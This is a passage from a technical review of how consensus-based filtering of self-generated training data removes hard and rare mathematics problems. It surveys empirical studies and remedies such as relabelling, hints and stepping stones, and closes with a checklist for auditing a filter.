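Hase and colleagues measured the decline by testing Llama 2 70B on college science and mathematics questions. SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science questions as examples and 57% with third-grade ones, so even the third-grade questions gave more than half the benefit of college questions.

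Kordi and colleagues' design probably makes transfer look worse than it would be after ordinary filtering, because each model was trained on only a tenth of the difficulty range. A filter leaves a mixture that leans towards easy problems but includes some medium ones, and even a few of those may greatly improve transfer to harder problems. The groups were also small, with about 130 questions each for GSM8K and MATH, so an accuracy near 50% on one group has a standard error of 4.4 points.

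Fine-tuning can also harm models for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained on MATH's own answers and solutions, every model got significantly worse, so they replaced the solutions with correct ones that models had written. Some of the losses on other benchmarks may also come from imitating unfamiliar text.

### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, had each model attempt each GSM8K training problem five times and then trained it on a tenth of the problems. They compared the tenth that the model failed most often with the tenth it solved most often, a tenth from the middle, and a random tenth. Every run used reference answers and the same number of updates. The table shows the gain on the GSM8K test in percentage points.

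| Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Every model did best when trained on the hardest tenth of the problems, but a random tenth came fairly close. The first three models did much worse when trained on the easiest problems, which a strict agreement filter tends to keep.

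The explanation lies in the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at a problem, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

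$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If each attempt is correct with probability $p$, a group of eight attempts is mixed, with both correct and incorrect answers, 57% of the time at $p = 0.9$, 99% at $p = 0.5$ and 94% at $p = 0.3$. If the correct answer is also the most common one, a filter that requires 70% agreement among ten attempts keeps about 99%, 17% and 1% of these problems, respectively. The filter therefore favors the problems that the model can learn least from. The model soon learns even less from them, because only 8% of groups are mixed once training has raised $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99.

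The measurements fit this account. When Qwen3-4B trained on the easiest tenth of the problems, 3.7% of the groups were mixed, compared with 34.1% when it trained on the hardest tenth. For Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, the figures were 20.9% and 55.2%, and the choice of problems made much less difference. The formula also gives zero for problems that a model never solves, so "hard" here has to mean hard but sometimes solvable by the model. Most GSM8K problems are easy enough to meet that condition.

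These gains are too large to come from better mathematics alone. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, so it can't have started above 61%, yet the smaller Qwen3-4B solved 84% of the much harder MATH500 in Chen and colleagues' tests. Many of the failures before training were probably due to answer format or length. In that case, the "hardest" tenth partly consisted of problems that the model answered in an unacceptable form, and training on the easiest tenth gave it little chance to correct this.

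Pikus and colleagues also report that only training on the hardest tenth improved Qwen3-4B's results on AIME 2025, from 33.3% to 40.0% with eight attempts allowed per problem. The test had 15 problems, so the model went from solving five to solving six.

### Why the studies disagree

SGR is a ratio, so it can be high even when training barely helps. Suppose a model solves 20% of the hard questions with no training, 22% after training on easy ones and 22.5% after training on hard ones. SGR is 80%, but the gain from training on easy questions is only two percentage points. Kordi and colleagues measured the gain itself. They had no same-difficulty result to compare it with, because testing a model on its own training group would have been meaningless. A small gain on the hardest group could therefore mean that training on easier questions doesn't carry over to it, or that no training of this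 kind would help. Because the two papers measured different things, both results could hold for the same model.

The studies also define difficulty differently. Human ratings agree only loosely with how hard problems are for models, so a set that people call easy usually contains some problems that are hard for a model. This overlap makes transfer from "easy" to "hard" look better than it would if the groups were separate. Agreement filters sort problems by the model's own behaviour, so Kordi and colleagues' definition is more relevant here.

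Another difference is whether training teaches a model something new. Hase and colleagues think their easy examples brought out knowledge the model had already acquired in pretraining. This must be at least partly right, since ten school questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues also tried trivially simple examples in the same format, to check that their easy examples did more than demonstrate the answer format. Accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format alone couldn't explain the results. BERT, an older language model that learned much less in pretraining, did poorly on commonsense questions after training only on easy ones.

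If this explanation is right, losing hard problems should matter most for models that don't yet know the methods those problems need. Tong and colleagues' results fit that prediction, since extra solutions to hard problems raised MATH scores much more for two small general-purpose models than for one pretrained extensively on mathematics.

The effect of easy problems also depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the solution to an easy problem even if it can already solve the problem. Under GRPO, a problem the model always solves contributes nothing to training. The same filtered dataset may therefore be adequate for fine-tuning but nearly useless for reinforcement learning.

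There is some evidence that models also gain more from related practice with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, gave small models the same planning tasks as graphs, as code and in ordinary language. Training on graphs or code alone didn't carry over reliably to ordinary language with any method. But a Qwen model that had 40 reinforcement learning updates on graphs and then 40 on language scored 78.2% on the language version, against 69.8% after 80 updates on language alone. With supervised fine-tuning, starting with graphs made almost no difference. The tasks differed in form rather than difficulty, so these results are only a rough guide to whether training on easy problems carries over to hard ones.

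### When labelled problems can stand in for missing ones

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student model can do well on examples that its teacher left unlabelled. The setting is classification, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. The teacher labels a covered set $S$, with some mistakes, and abstains on an uncovered set $T$. An agreement filter similarly abstains on problems where agreement falls below its threshold.

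The theory relies on neighbours, which might be paraphrases of an example or texts with similar embeddings. A student that usually gives neighbours the same label can extend what it learned on $S$ to nearby examples in $T$. For this to work, the two sets have to be well connected. Let $A$ be the correctly labelled covered examples of one class, $B$ the uncovered examples of that class, and $\mathcal{N}(U)$ all the neighbours of a set $U$. The expansion condition is that every subset $U$ of $B$ with $P(U \mid B) > q$ satisfies

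$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B).$$

In words, any sizeable group of uncovered examples has neighbours that make up a sizeable share of the correctly labelled ones.

A simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose the student always gives neighbours the same label, and let $U$ be the uncovered examples that it gets wrong. It must then also be wrong on their neighbours in $A$. If it is wrong on only a fraction $e$ of $A$, those neighbours can't make up more than $e$ of the set, so

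$$P(U \mid B) \le \max\left(q,\ \frac{e}{c}\right).$$

If $e = 5\%$ and $q$ is small, the student is wrong on at most 10% of the uncovered examples when $c = 0.5$, and at most 50% when $c = 0.1$. Lang and colleagues also prove more general bounds for students whose predictions on neighbouring examples agree only on average.

Filtering weakens the connection because it tends to remove a hard problem's neighbours along with the problem. Suppose a missing problem has five neighbours of medium difficulty in the original pool, each with the 17% chance of passing a 70% threshold calculated earlier. The chance that none of them survives is $0.83^5$, or 39%. At a 50% threshold, where 62% of medium problems pass, that chance is under 1%. If the five neighbours are as hard as the missing problem and pass 1% of the time, it is 95%. The theory's guarantee does not cover problems with no labelled neighbours.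 The calculation assumes that the neighbours survive independently, but a model that is inconsistent on one problem is probably inconsistent on similar ones, so more problems would have no labelled neighbours in practice.

Lang and colleagues assume that the teacher is wrong on fewer than half of the covered examples in each class. A filtered dataset can meet this condition overall but not among its hard problems, if most of the hard problems that survive are cases of false consensus. The labelled problems most similar to the ones the filter removed would then mislead the student.

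How well connected two sets are also depends on the student. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and skips all others. A student that only counts words can match these labels by learning those two words, which leaves it useless on every other review. A student built on pretrained sentence embeddings corrects some of the teacher's mistakes and does reasonably well on the reviews the teacher skipped. Two mathematics problems may likewise be connected only for a model that recognises the method they share. This would help explain why models with more pretraining need fewer hard examples.

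The theory applies to mathematics only by analogy. Two reviews can share a label, but neighbouring mathematics problems usually have different answers, so the method has to carry over instead of the answer. Lang and colleagues show that researchers can check expansion from a finite sample of data. Checking it on a set of mathematics problems before and after filtering would be a useful test of how much a threshold reduces expansion.

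### Breadth of topics and skills

A training set can lose breadth without becoming easier, and *SPARQ* examines difficulty and breadth separately. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote new problems based on the MATH training set, and a 9-billion-parameter model attempted each one 16 times. The researchers kept problems that the smaller model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, and had another model list the skills each required, such as factoring polynomials. From this pool they built training sets of equal size that were harder than average, more varied in skills, both, or randomly selected.

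Training on harder problems improved scores on problems like those in the training data. With about 33,000 examples, training on a set with an average failure rate of 80% led to a MATH score more than 2.5 points higher than training on a set with an average failure rate of 20%. *SPARQ* found that removing easy solutions hurt when data was plentiful, but this doesn't contradict the result above, because the removal also shrank the training set from 500,000 examples to 350,000.

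Choosing training problems for variety in skills made little difference on MATH but helped on the harder AIME. With 96 attempts per problem, the model trained on the varied set solved 25% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 19% for the model trained on a random set. The advantage became clear only with 16 or more attempts, so variety seems to have widened the range of problems the model could sometimes solve without making it much more reliable on a single try. The set chosen for both difficulty and variety did best overall.

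Steering generation towards variety worked less well than selecting for it. When the researchers steered the problem-writing model towards unusual combinations of skills and hard problems, the training set covered about 3,000 combinations instead of 2,000. But the model trained on it scored 44% on MATH, against 47% with plain generation, and also did worse on AIME. One reason is that fewer of the problems were usable. Another is that harder generated problems were more likely to be invalid, and the steered process used them as examples for new ones.

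Narrow training can also hurt performance on problems that are no harder than the training problems. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, fine-tuned models on correct solutions that the models had generated. Llama 2 7B gained 9.3 points on GSM8K but lost 11.5 on MAWPS, a collection of mostly simpler word problems, and 18.8 on SAT mathematics questions. Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to memorisation, because the layers that changed most were those that contribute least to mathematical reasoning. That evidence is indirect, and unfamiliar answer formats may also have contributed. In a related experiment, combining the trained model's weights with the original model's removed the losses and kept the gain on GSM8K. The training had apparently overridden skills that the model already had, rather than failed to teach them.

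How a model writes its solutions may also affect how well it handles unfamiliar problems. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees extra information about a problem and acts as the teacher. The more information the teacher had, the less uncertainty it expressed, and the student learned to reason in the same confident way. When the training tasks covered a narrow range, the student improved quickly on them but did worse on unfamiliar problems, because expressing doubt and changing course helps with those. Kim and colleagues observed performance drops of up to 40% across four models.

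An agreement filter could have a milder version of this effect. It keeps problems on which the model's answers usually agree, so the solutions it keeps probably contain fewer doubts and corrections than solutions to the discarded problems would. A model trained on them would get little practice at noticing and correcting mistakes, even if the filtered set still covered every topic. This is only an inference from the self-distillation results, but counting expressions of doubt in the solutions before and after filtering would be an easy way to check it.

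## Ways to keep hard and rare problems in the training set

Developers can recover many of the difficult problems that a filter removes. If they have reference answers, this mostly requires sampling more attempts at each problem or giving the model hints. Otherwise, they need a better labeller or a training method that doesn't depend on choosing one answer to each problem.

### Relabelling the discarded problems

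Shi and colleagues' method has a second stage that returns to the problems the filter discarded. By then the strong model has trained on the weak model's filtered answers and solves more problems than the weak model does. It attempts each discarded problem several times, and a second agreement filter, with its own threshold, keeps the problems on which its attempts agree. The researchers add these to the first training set and fine-tune a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined data. This stage needs no reference answers, but it requires another round of sampling and another fine-tuning run on the larger model.

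The second filter has the same bias as the first, though a better labeller weakens that bias. In the invented pool of 1,000 problems used earlier, a 70% threshold kept 2 of the 200 hard problems and 52 of the 300 medium ones. Suppose the newly trained model gives its leading answer in 50% of attempts at hard problems, up from 30%, and in 70% of attempts at medium ones, up from 50%. A second pass at the same threshold brings back about 34 hard problems and 161 medium ones. Hard problems then make up nearly 5% of the combined set, up from 0.4% but still far below their 20% share of the pool.

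Shi and colleagues report a fuller recovery than this. In their charts, the combined set closely resembles the original in difficulty, and several smaller topics regain some of their share.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. For Llama 3 70B, the best MATH500 score rose from 34.4% to 35.2%, a gain of four problems out of 500, which is well within sampling error. The other four second-stage thresholds scored below 34.4%. Of the 15 combinations of first and second thresholds that the researchers tried with this model on MATH, only four beat the matching first-stage result.

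Other results are more encouraging. On GSM8K, all 16 combinations improved on the first stage for Llama, by about three-quarters of a point on average, and the best score went from 80.3% to 81.5%. The DeepSeek model improved in nine of ten combinations on the full set of 5,000 MATH test problems, where the standard error of a difference is about 0.8 points:

| First threshold | After the first stage | Best score after the second stage |
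|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 17.6% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 16.8% | 20.5% |

The gain was largest after the strictest first filter. Relabelling seems to work mainly as insurance against a first threshold that was too high.

The second filter also helps. When Shi and colleagues returned every discarded GSM8K problem with the new model's unfiltered answers, Llama's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points at three of four first-stage thresholds and stayed the same at the fourth. In the FLAMES experiments, by contrast, uncertain problems helped even with mostly wrong labels. The number of discarded problems may explain the difference, since the FLAMES filter had discarded 60,000, whereas GSM8K has only about 7,000 problems in total and the weak model was already consistent on most of them.

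A third pass added little. Shi and colleagues tried it only with the DeepSeek models, at three thresholds per dataset. The best threshold raised accuracy from 72.9% to 73.8% on GSM8K and from 21.8% to 22.4% on MATH500, and the others brought no improvement.

Relabelling also doesn't correct wrong consensus answers that passed the first filter, because the new model answers only the discarded problems. Those answers stay in the training set even if the new model could now correct them.

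### More attempts at hard problems

Tong and colleagues decide in advance how many correct solutions each problem should have, then sample until they reach that number. Their first rule sets it at 40 for every problem. Their second makes it proportional to difficulty, measured by the share of attempts that fail, with up to 192 for the hardest problems. The second rule could leave a very easy problem with no solutions, so they guarantee it at least one. With a small training set, that guarantee raised accuracy on GSM8K by about eight points.

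If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, collecting $k$ correct solutions takes $k/p$ attempts on average:

| Success rate | Attempts for 40 solutions | Solutions under the proportional rule | Attempts under the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 96 | 192 |
| 5% | 800 | 182 | about 3,650 |
| 0.5% | 8,000 | 191 | about 38,200 |

Capping the attempts per problem limits the total computation. Under a cap of 2,048, a problem with a 0.5% success rate ends up with about ten correct solutions instead of 40. With that cap, over 90% of problems reached their target under the equal rule, using about 5 million attempts. The proportional rule needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million attempts to get as far. Tong and colleagues went past 95%, which took about 150 million attempts and the equivalent of 160 days on one A100 graphics processor. Most of that computation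 went on the last few per cent of problems. They suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might have reduced accuracy only slightly.

As described earlier, the extra solutions produced large gains on MATH and OlympiadBench for small general-purpose models, but much smaller gains for models that started with more mathematical knowledge.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, use a cheaper schedule. The model makes two attempts at every problem, ten more at those it hasn't solved, and 100 more at those it still hasn't solved. The average number of attempts per problem is

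$$2 + 10(1-p)^2 + 100(1-p)^{12},$$

which comes to about 5, 65 and 106 at the three success rates in the table. Multiplying by the success rate gives about 2.3, 3.3 and 0.5 correct solutions. The schedule therefore removes the bias between easy and moderately hard problems for a small fraction of the cost. But a problem with a 0.5% success rate still has a 57% chance of ending up with no solution at all, and Tong and colleagues found that hard problems need several solutions each before they help much.

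Both methods depend on reference answers. Without them, extra attempts only make an agreement filter stricter on hard problems. Even with them, the solutions get less trustworthy as the success rate falls. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 reaches the right answer by luck or by cancelling errors. Then about one accepted solution in 500 is flawed on a problem the model properly solves half the time, compared with one in six on a problem it properly solves 0.5% of the time. A wrong reference answer is worse, because the program keeps sampling until it has collected solutions that reach the wrong number.

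### Hints

Hints raise the model's success rate, so it needs fewer attempts. Ding and colleagues first let the model make eight ordinary attempts at each problem. If fewer than half succeed, it gets up to eight more with hints. The model then trains on the successful solutions paired with the original problem, without the hints.

They tested four kinds of help:

- The model sees the reference answer and has to write reasoning that leads to it.
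- The model sees a complete worked solution.
- After a failed attempt, a stronger model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, explains the mistake. It can see the reference solution.
- After repeated failures, the model sees the first steps of the worked solution, and more steps if it keeps failing.

For Llama 3 8B, the results after four rounds were:

| Help | Total attempts | Training problems solved | Average of three tests | MATH |
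|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 8 attempts | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% | 11.7% |
| None, up to 64 on hard problems | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% | 14.4% |
| None, up to 128 on hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% | 9.7% |
| Reference answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% | 13.8% |
| Complete solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% | 14.2% |
| Feedback from a stronger model | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% | 15.5% |
| First steps of a solution | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% | 15.5% |

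Every kind of hint beat unaided sampling on the three-test average, using a quarter as many attempts as the largest unaided run. That run's drop to 9.7% on MATH has no obvious cause and suggests that a single training run can be off by several points. The advantage of showing the first steps is better supported, because this hint gave the best average for three of the four models in the study and the second-best for the fourth.

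Of the four kinds of hint, showing the first steps also led the model to solve the fewest training problems. Keeping a problem in the dataset is evidently not enough if the model learns little from its solution. A model that has seen the final answer can write reasoning that ends in that answer without supporting it, and a correctness filter will accept the solution because the answer matches. Ding and colleagues found that a model shown a complete solution tended to skip steps when writing its own. A model shown only the first steps has to work out the rest.

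Weak models benefit least from seeing the answer alone, since they struggle to reason backwards from it. In a version of the experiment where models wrote programs instead of prose, showing the answer raised the average score on the three main tests by 0.6 points for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for a 13-billion-parameter one. Showing the first steps raised the average by 3.4 and 5.2 points, respectively.

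On MATH, the hints mostly recovered what Llama 3 had lost through ordinary self-training, and even the best ones left it only half a point above its first-round score. All four kinds of hint also need a reference answer, and three need a worked solution, which developers who rely on an agreement filter usually lack.

### Quotas for each topic and level

A developer can instead keep the same proportion of problems from every topic, or from every combination of topic and level, and choose those with the highest agreement within each group. This gives each group its own threshold. The method requires topic and level labels, and with ten attempts per problem many agreement scores will tie, so the developer has to fill the last few places at random.

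A quota for each topic restores the topic mix but can lower label accuracy. Suppose two topics have 1,000 problems each, and a 70% confidence threshold keeps 600 problems from the first and 200 from the second, with 95% of the labels correct in each. A quota of 400 per topic would add 200 lower-confidence problems from the second topic. If 60% of those labels are correct, the second topic's label accuracy falls from 95% to about 78%. Keeping the threshold and cutting the first topic to 200 problems preserves label accuracy but shrinks the training set from 800 problems to 400. Giving the second topic's problems three times the weight in training keeps all 800 problems and the 95% accuracy, but it also triples the influence of each wrong label in that topic.

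Evidence on group-specific thresholds comes mainly from image classification, where FlexMatch's adaptive thresholds had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues kept each method's threshold and trained a second network to pick out useful images among those discarded and propose better labels for them. This lowered the error rate in all 30 combinations of method and dataset setting, by 1.5 points on average. Returning the chosen images with their original labels gave worse results than leaving them out. That agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding on GSM8K and counts against simply lowering the threshold for a weak topic.

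### Filters that remove both extremes

Some filters also discard problems that the model has already mastered. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, a model writes its own problems and answers from a list of topics, and each problem has to pass two tests. First, the model must reach the same answer when it solves the problem again and when it solves a paraphrase. This removes many ambiguous or broken problems. Then the current version of the model attempts the problem several times, and the filter drops the problem if every attempt gives the expected answer, since the model would learn little from it. As the model improves, more problems fail this second test, so the set gets harder. The second test is the consensus requirement that added 2.3 points in the results described earlier.

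Removing mastered problems does little to raise the share of hard ones unless the lower cut-off is also reduced. In the pool of 1,000, keeping only the problems on which seven, eight or nine of ten attempts agree leaves about 319 easy problems, 51 medium ones and 2 hard ones. Hard problems make up 0.6% of this set, compared with 0.4% under the ordinary filter.

This kind of filter also does not protect topics that the developer forgot to list. A Gemma model with about 2 billion effective parameters scored 56.5% on MATH500. Training it on topics from GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, raised the score to 64.1%. Training it instead on topics from MMLU and HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, lowered the score to 48.0%. Errors that the model makes consistently also pass the first test.

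*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a filter that uses reference answers to remove both the easiest and the hardest problems. The developers began with 699,000 mathematics problems, of which 501,000 had usable formats. They had Mistral Large 2 attempt each one 16 times, then removed the problems it never solved and those it solved very often. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest with reinforcement learning and used this stronger model to screen the whole original collection again, including the problems rejected the first time. The final set had 38,000 problems.

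Sixteen failed attempts by a weak model don't show whether a problem is hard or impossible. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is $0.98^{16}$, or 72%. If a stronger model solves it 20% of the time, the chance is under 3%. *Magistral* calls the second screening with the stronger model crucial for this reason, but the published totals don't show how many hard problems it kept in the training set.

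The developers also removed problems where most of the stronger model's attempts agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference. This is a sensible way to catch wrong reference answers, but it also discards hard problems with correct references when most attempts agree on the same wrong answer. Those are problems where the model most needs correcting. Having a person or a better model check the disputed problems would avoid losing them.

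### Withholding the label instead of the problem

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, keep uncertain problems in training but don't always pick an answer to treat as correct. Their method is a form of test-time reinforcement learning, which ordinarily rewards the majority answer, however small the majority.

Small majorities are dangerous in this setting because of how GRPO scales its rewards. If a fraction $f$ of attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded attempt receives the weight

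$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

The weight is 1 when half of the attempts agree and 3 when only a tenth agree, so updates push harder towards the majority answer when it has less support.

Yan and colleagues reward an answer only if at least 37.5% of attempts give it and it leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise an answer if fewer than 12.5% of attempts give it and the model was more uncertain than average while writing those attempts, as measured by token entropy. The model can then learn which answers to avoid on a hard problem, even when the right one is unknown. On AMC problems, nearly all of the penalised answers were wrong.

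The method helped most where votes were most scattered. With 32 attempts per problem, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 8.4% on AIME 2025, against 2.6% with ordinary majority voting, a difference of fewer than two of the 30 problems. On MATH500, it scored 68.2% with the method and 66.9% with majority voting. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model showed a larger gap on AIME, 26.9% against 16.8%.

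Withholding labels did not work by itself. Without the penalties, the smaller model scored 1.2% on AIME, slightly below its 1.9% before any training. It also did worse than majority voting on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, by 2.1 points with 32 attempts and 4.0 with 64. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model knew too little physics to answer consistently, and that the program failed to merge correct answers with different forms and roundings, which made votes look more scattered than they were and led the method to withhold rewards too often.

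The model also lost some breadth after training on AIME. Its chance of solving an AMC problem at least once in 16 attempts fell from 67.5% to 60.2%, compared with a fall to 54.2% under ordinary majority voting.

### Easier related problems

Chen and colleagues' method, STONE, also keeps hard problems without labelling them. It uses agreement only on easier problems, where agreement is more reliable.

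The model first attempts each problem eight times and selects the problems that a strict filter would discard, those on which at most six attempts agree.

In the second step, the model writes three easier problems related to each selected one, which Chen and colleagues call stepping stones. For a problem about the sum of the fifth powers of three cosines, the stones were to find the sum of the cosines and the sum of their squares. The model attempts each stone eight times. A stone passes if at least six attempts agree, if agreement is higher than on the original problem, and if its answer differs from the most common answer to the original. The last condition removes stones that only restate the problem, whose solutions would reintroduce the unreliable vote. At most two stones per problem go forward.

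In the third step, the model, as the student, attempts the original problem without the stones. A fixed copy of the original model acts as the teacher and is given the problem together with worked solutions to the stones, with the final answers removed. At each token of the student's attempt, the teacher computes the probability of each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher doesn't write a solution itself. The method never requires the answer to the hard problem, and the trained model doesn't need the stones when it is used.

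The table shows the gain in average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Source of the training signal | Qwen3-4B, long reasoning | Qwen3-8B, long reasoning | Qwen3-4B, short | Qwen3-8B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for matching the majority answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Teacher sees a majority-vote solution | 2.2 | 1.9 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Teacher sees the reference solution | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
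| Teacher sees stepping stones | 2.7 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 22.7 |

The first three rows are published results from different training settings, which may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues therefore ran another comparison on the selected problems with identical settings. Without long reasoning, replacing the stones with the model's own majority-vote solution lowered the average by 8.9 points for the smaller model and 8.3 for the larger. With long reasoning, the averages for stones, majority-vote solutions and reference solutions were within about half a point of each other.

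The advantage is large only for short answers. Before any training, Qwen3-8B already scored 76.1% with long reasoning, compared with 43.6% without it. Much of the 22.7-point gain may come from the model using abilities it already had when it gives shorter answers. The gains were smaller on a Gemma model, where STONE did about as well as training with reference solutions.

Surprisingly, stones can beat a reference solution even though they hardly help the teacher find the answer. The teacher solved 46% of the problems unaided, barely more with stones, and most of them with a full solution. Chen and colleagues suggest that a full solution makes the teacher score against one approach that the student can't see, while stones, as worked examples of related problems, help the teacher judge whichever approach the student takes.

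Many of the stones are flawed. Claude Opus 5 checked the ones Qwen3-4B wrote and judged 78% of the accepted stones to be both well posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of the rejected ones. Among accepted stones for which the majority answer to the original problem was wrong, the figure was 81%, so the quality of the stones did not depend on the model getting the hard problem right.

Two groups of problems still drop out: those with no stones that pass, and those on which seven or eight attempts agree on a wrong answer. Problems in the second group never enter the first step, so the method avoids reinforcing the error but doesn't correct it. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and only with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

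### Choosing between them

The deciding question is usually whether reliable reference answers exist.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | A newly trained model that beats the first labeller | Second round of sampling and fine-tuning | Many medium problems, some hard ones and small topics |
| More attempts | Reference answers and occasional success | Up to thousands of attempts per hard problem | A chosen number of solutions at each difficulty |
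| Hints | Reference answers, usually with worked solutions | 20% to 60% more attempts than ordinary self-training | Nearly all problems, sometimes with shallow reasoning |
| Quotas | Topic and level labels | More wrong labels or less data | The original mix |
| Second screening | Reference answers and a stronger model | Two full screenings and a trial training run | Hard problems that the stronger model sometimes solves |
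| Withheld labels | Only the problems | Reinforcement learning with 32 or more attempts per problem | Uncertain problems, without a forced answer |
| Stepping stones | Only the problems | About 24 extra attempts per uncertain problem | Uncertain problems, without any answer |

Some of these methods work well together. For example, a developer who has reference answers for a tenth of the problems could use hints on those problems and stepping stones on the rest.

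### Auditing a filter before training

An audit costs little compared with a training run, and it shows which remedy the data needs.

1. **Save everything.** For every problem, including those the filter rejects, record the topic, the difficulty level, all the final answers and the agreement. Take the difficulty level from people or from unrelated models. If it comes from the labelling model's own attempts, the audit will be circular.

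2. **Count by topic and level together.** Make a table with the number of problems that enter and leave the filter in each combination. Merge combinations with fewer than about 30 problems, because at a 70% retention rate the standard error there is already more than eight percentage points.

3. **Compare each topic with what its difficulty predicts.** Suppose a topic has 170 problems at level 5, and the filter keeps 20% of level 5 problems overall. It should keep about 34 of them, give or take five. If it keeps 14, difficulty level doesn't explain the loss. The permutation test and standardised rates described earlier do the same for the whole table.

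4. **Run the filter again with new attempts.** Losses that appear in only one of the two runs are probably chance.

5. **Check labels separately at each level.** In the invented pool with 22 surviving hard problems out of 567, a random sample of 200 would contain about eight hard ones, too few to reveal much. Draw 50 from each level instead, or all of them if there are fewer, and compare the labels with reference answers or an expert's.

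6. **Read a sample of the rejected hard problems.** If most are broken, the filter is doing its job. If most are sound and the right answer turns up among the attempts, relabelling or more sampling should recover them. If the right answer never turns up, more attempts of the same kind will probably be wasted, and the choice is between hints, a stronger labeller and stepping stones.

7. **Set the limits before looking at the results.** A developer might decide, for example, that no topic's retention rate may fall below half the overall rate and that label accuracy at level 5 must reach 80%. The second limit matters as much as the first, because a looser threshold can always restore the counts by letting in wrong answers.
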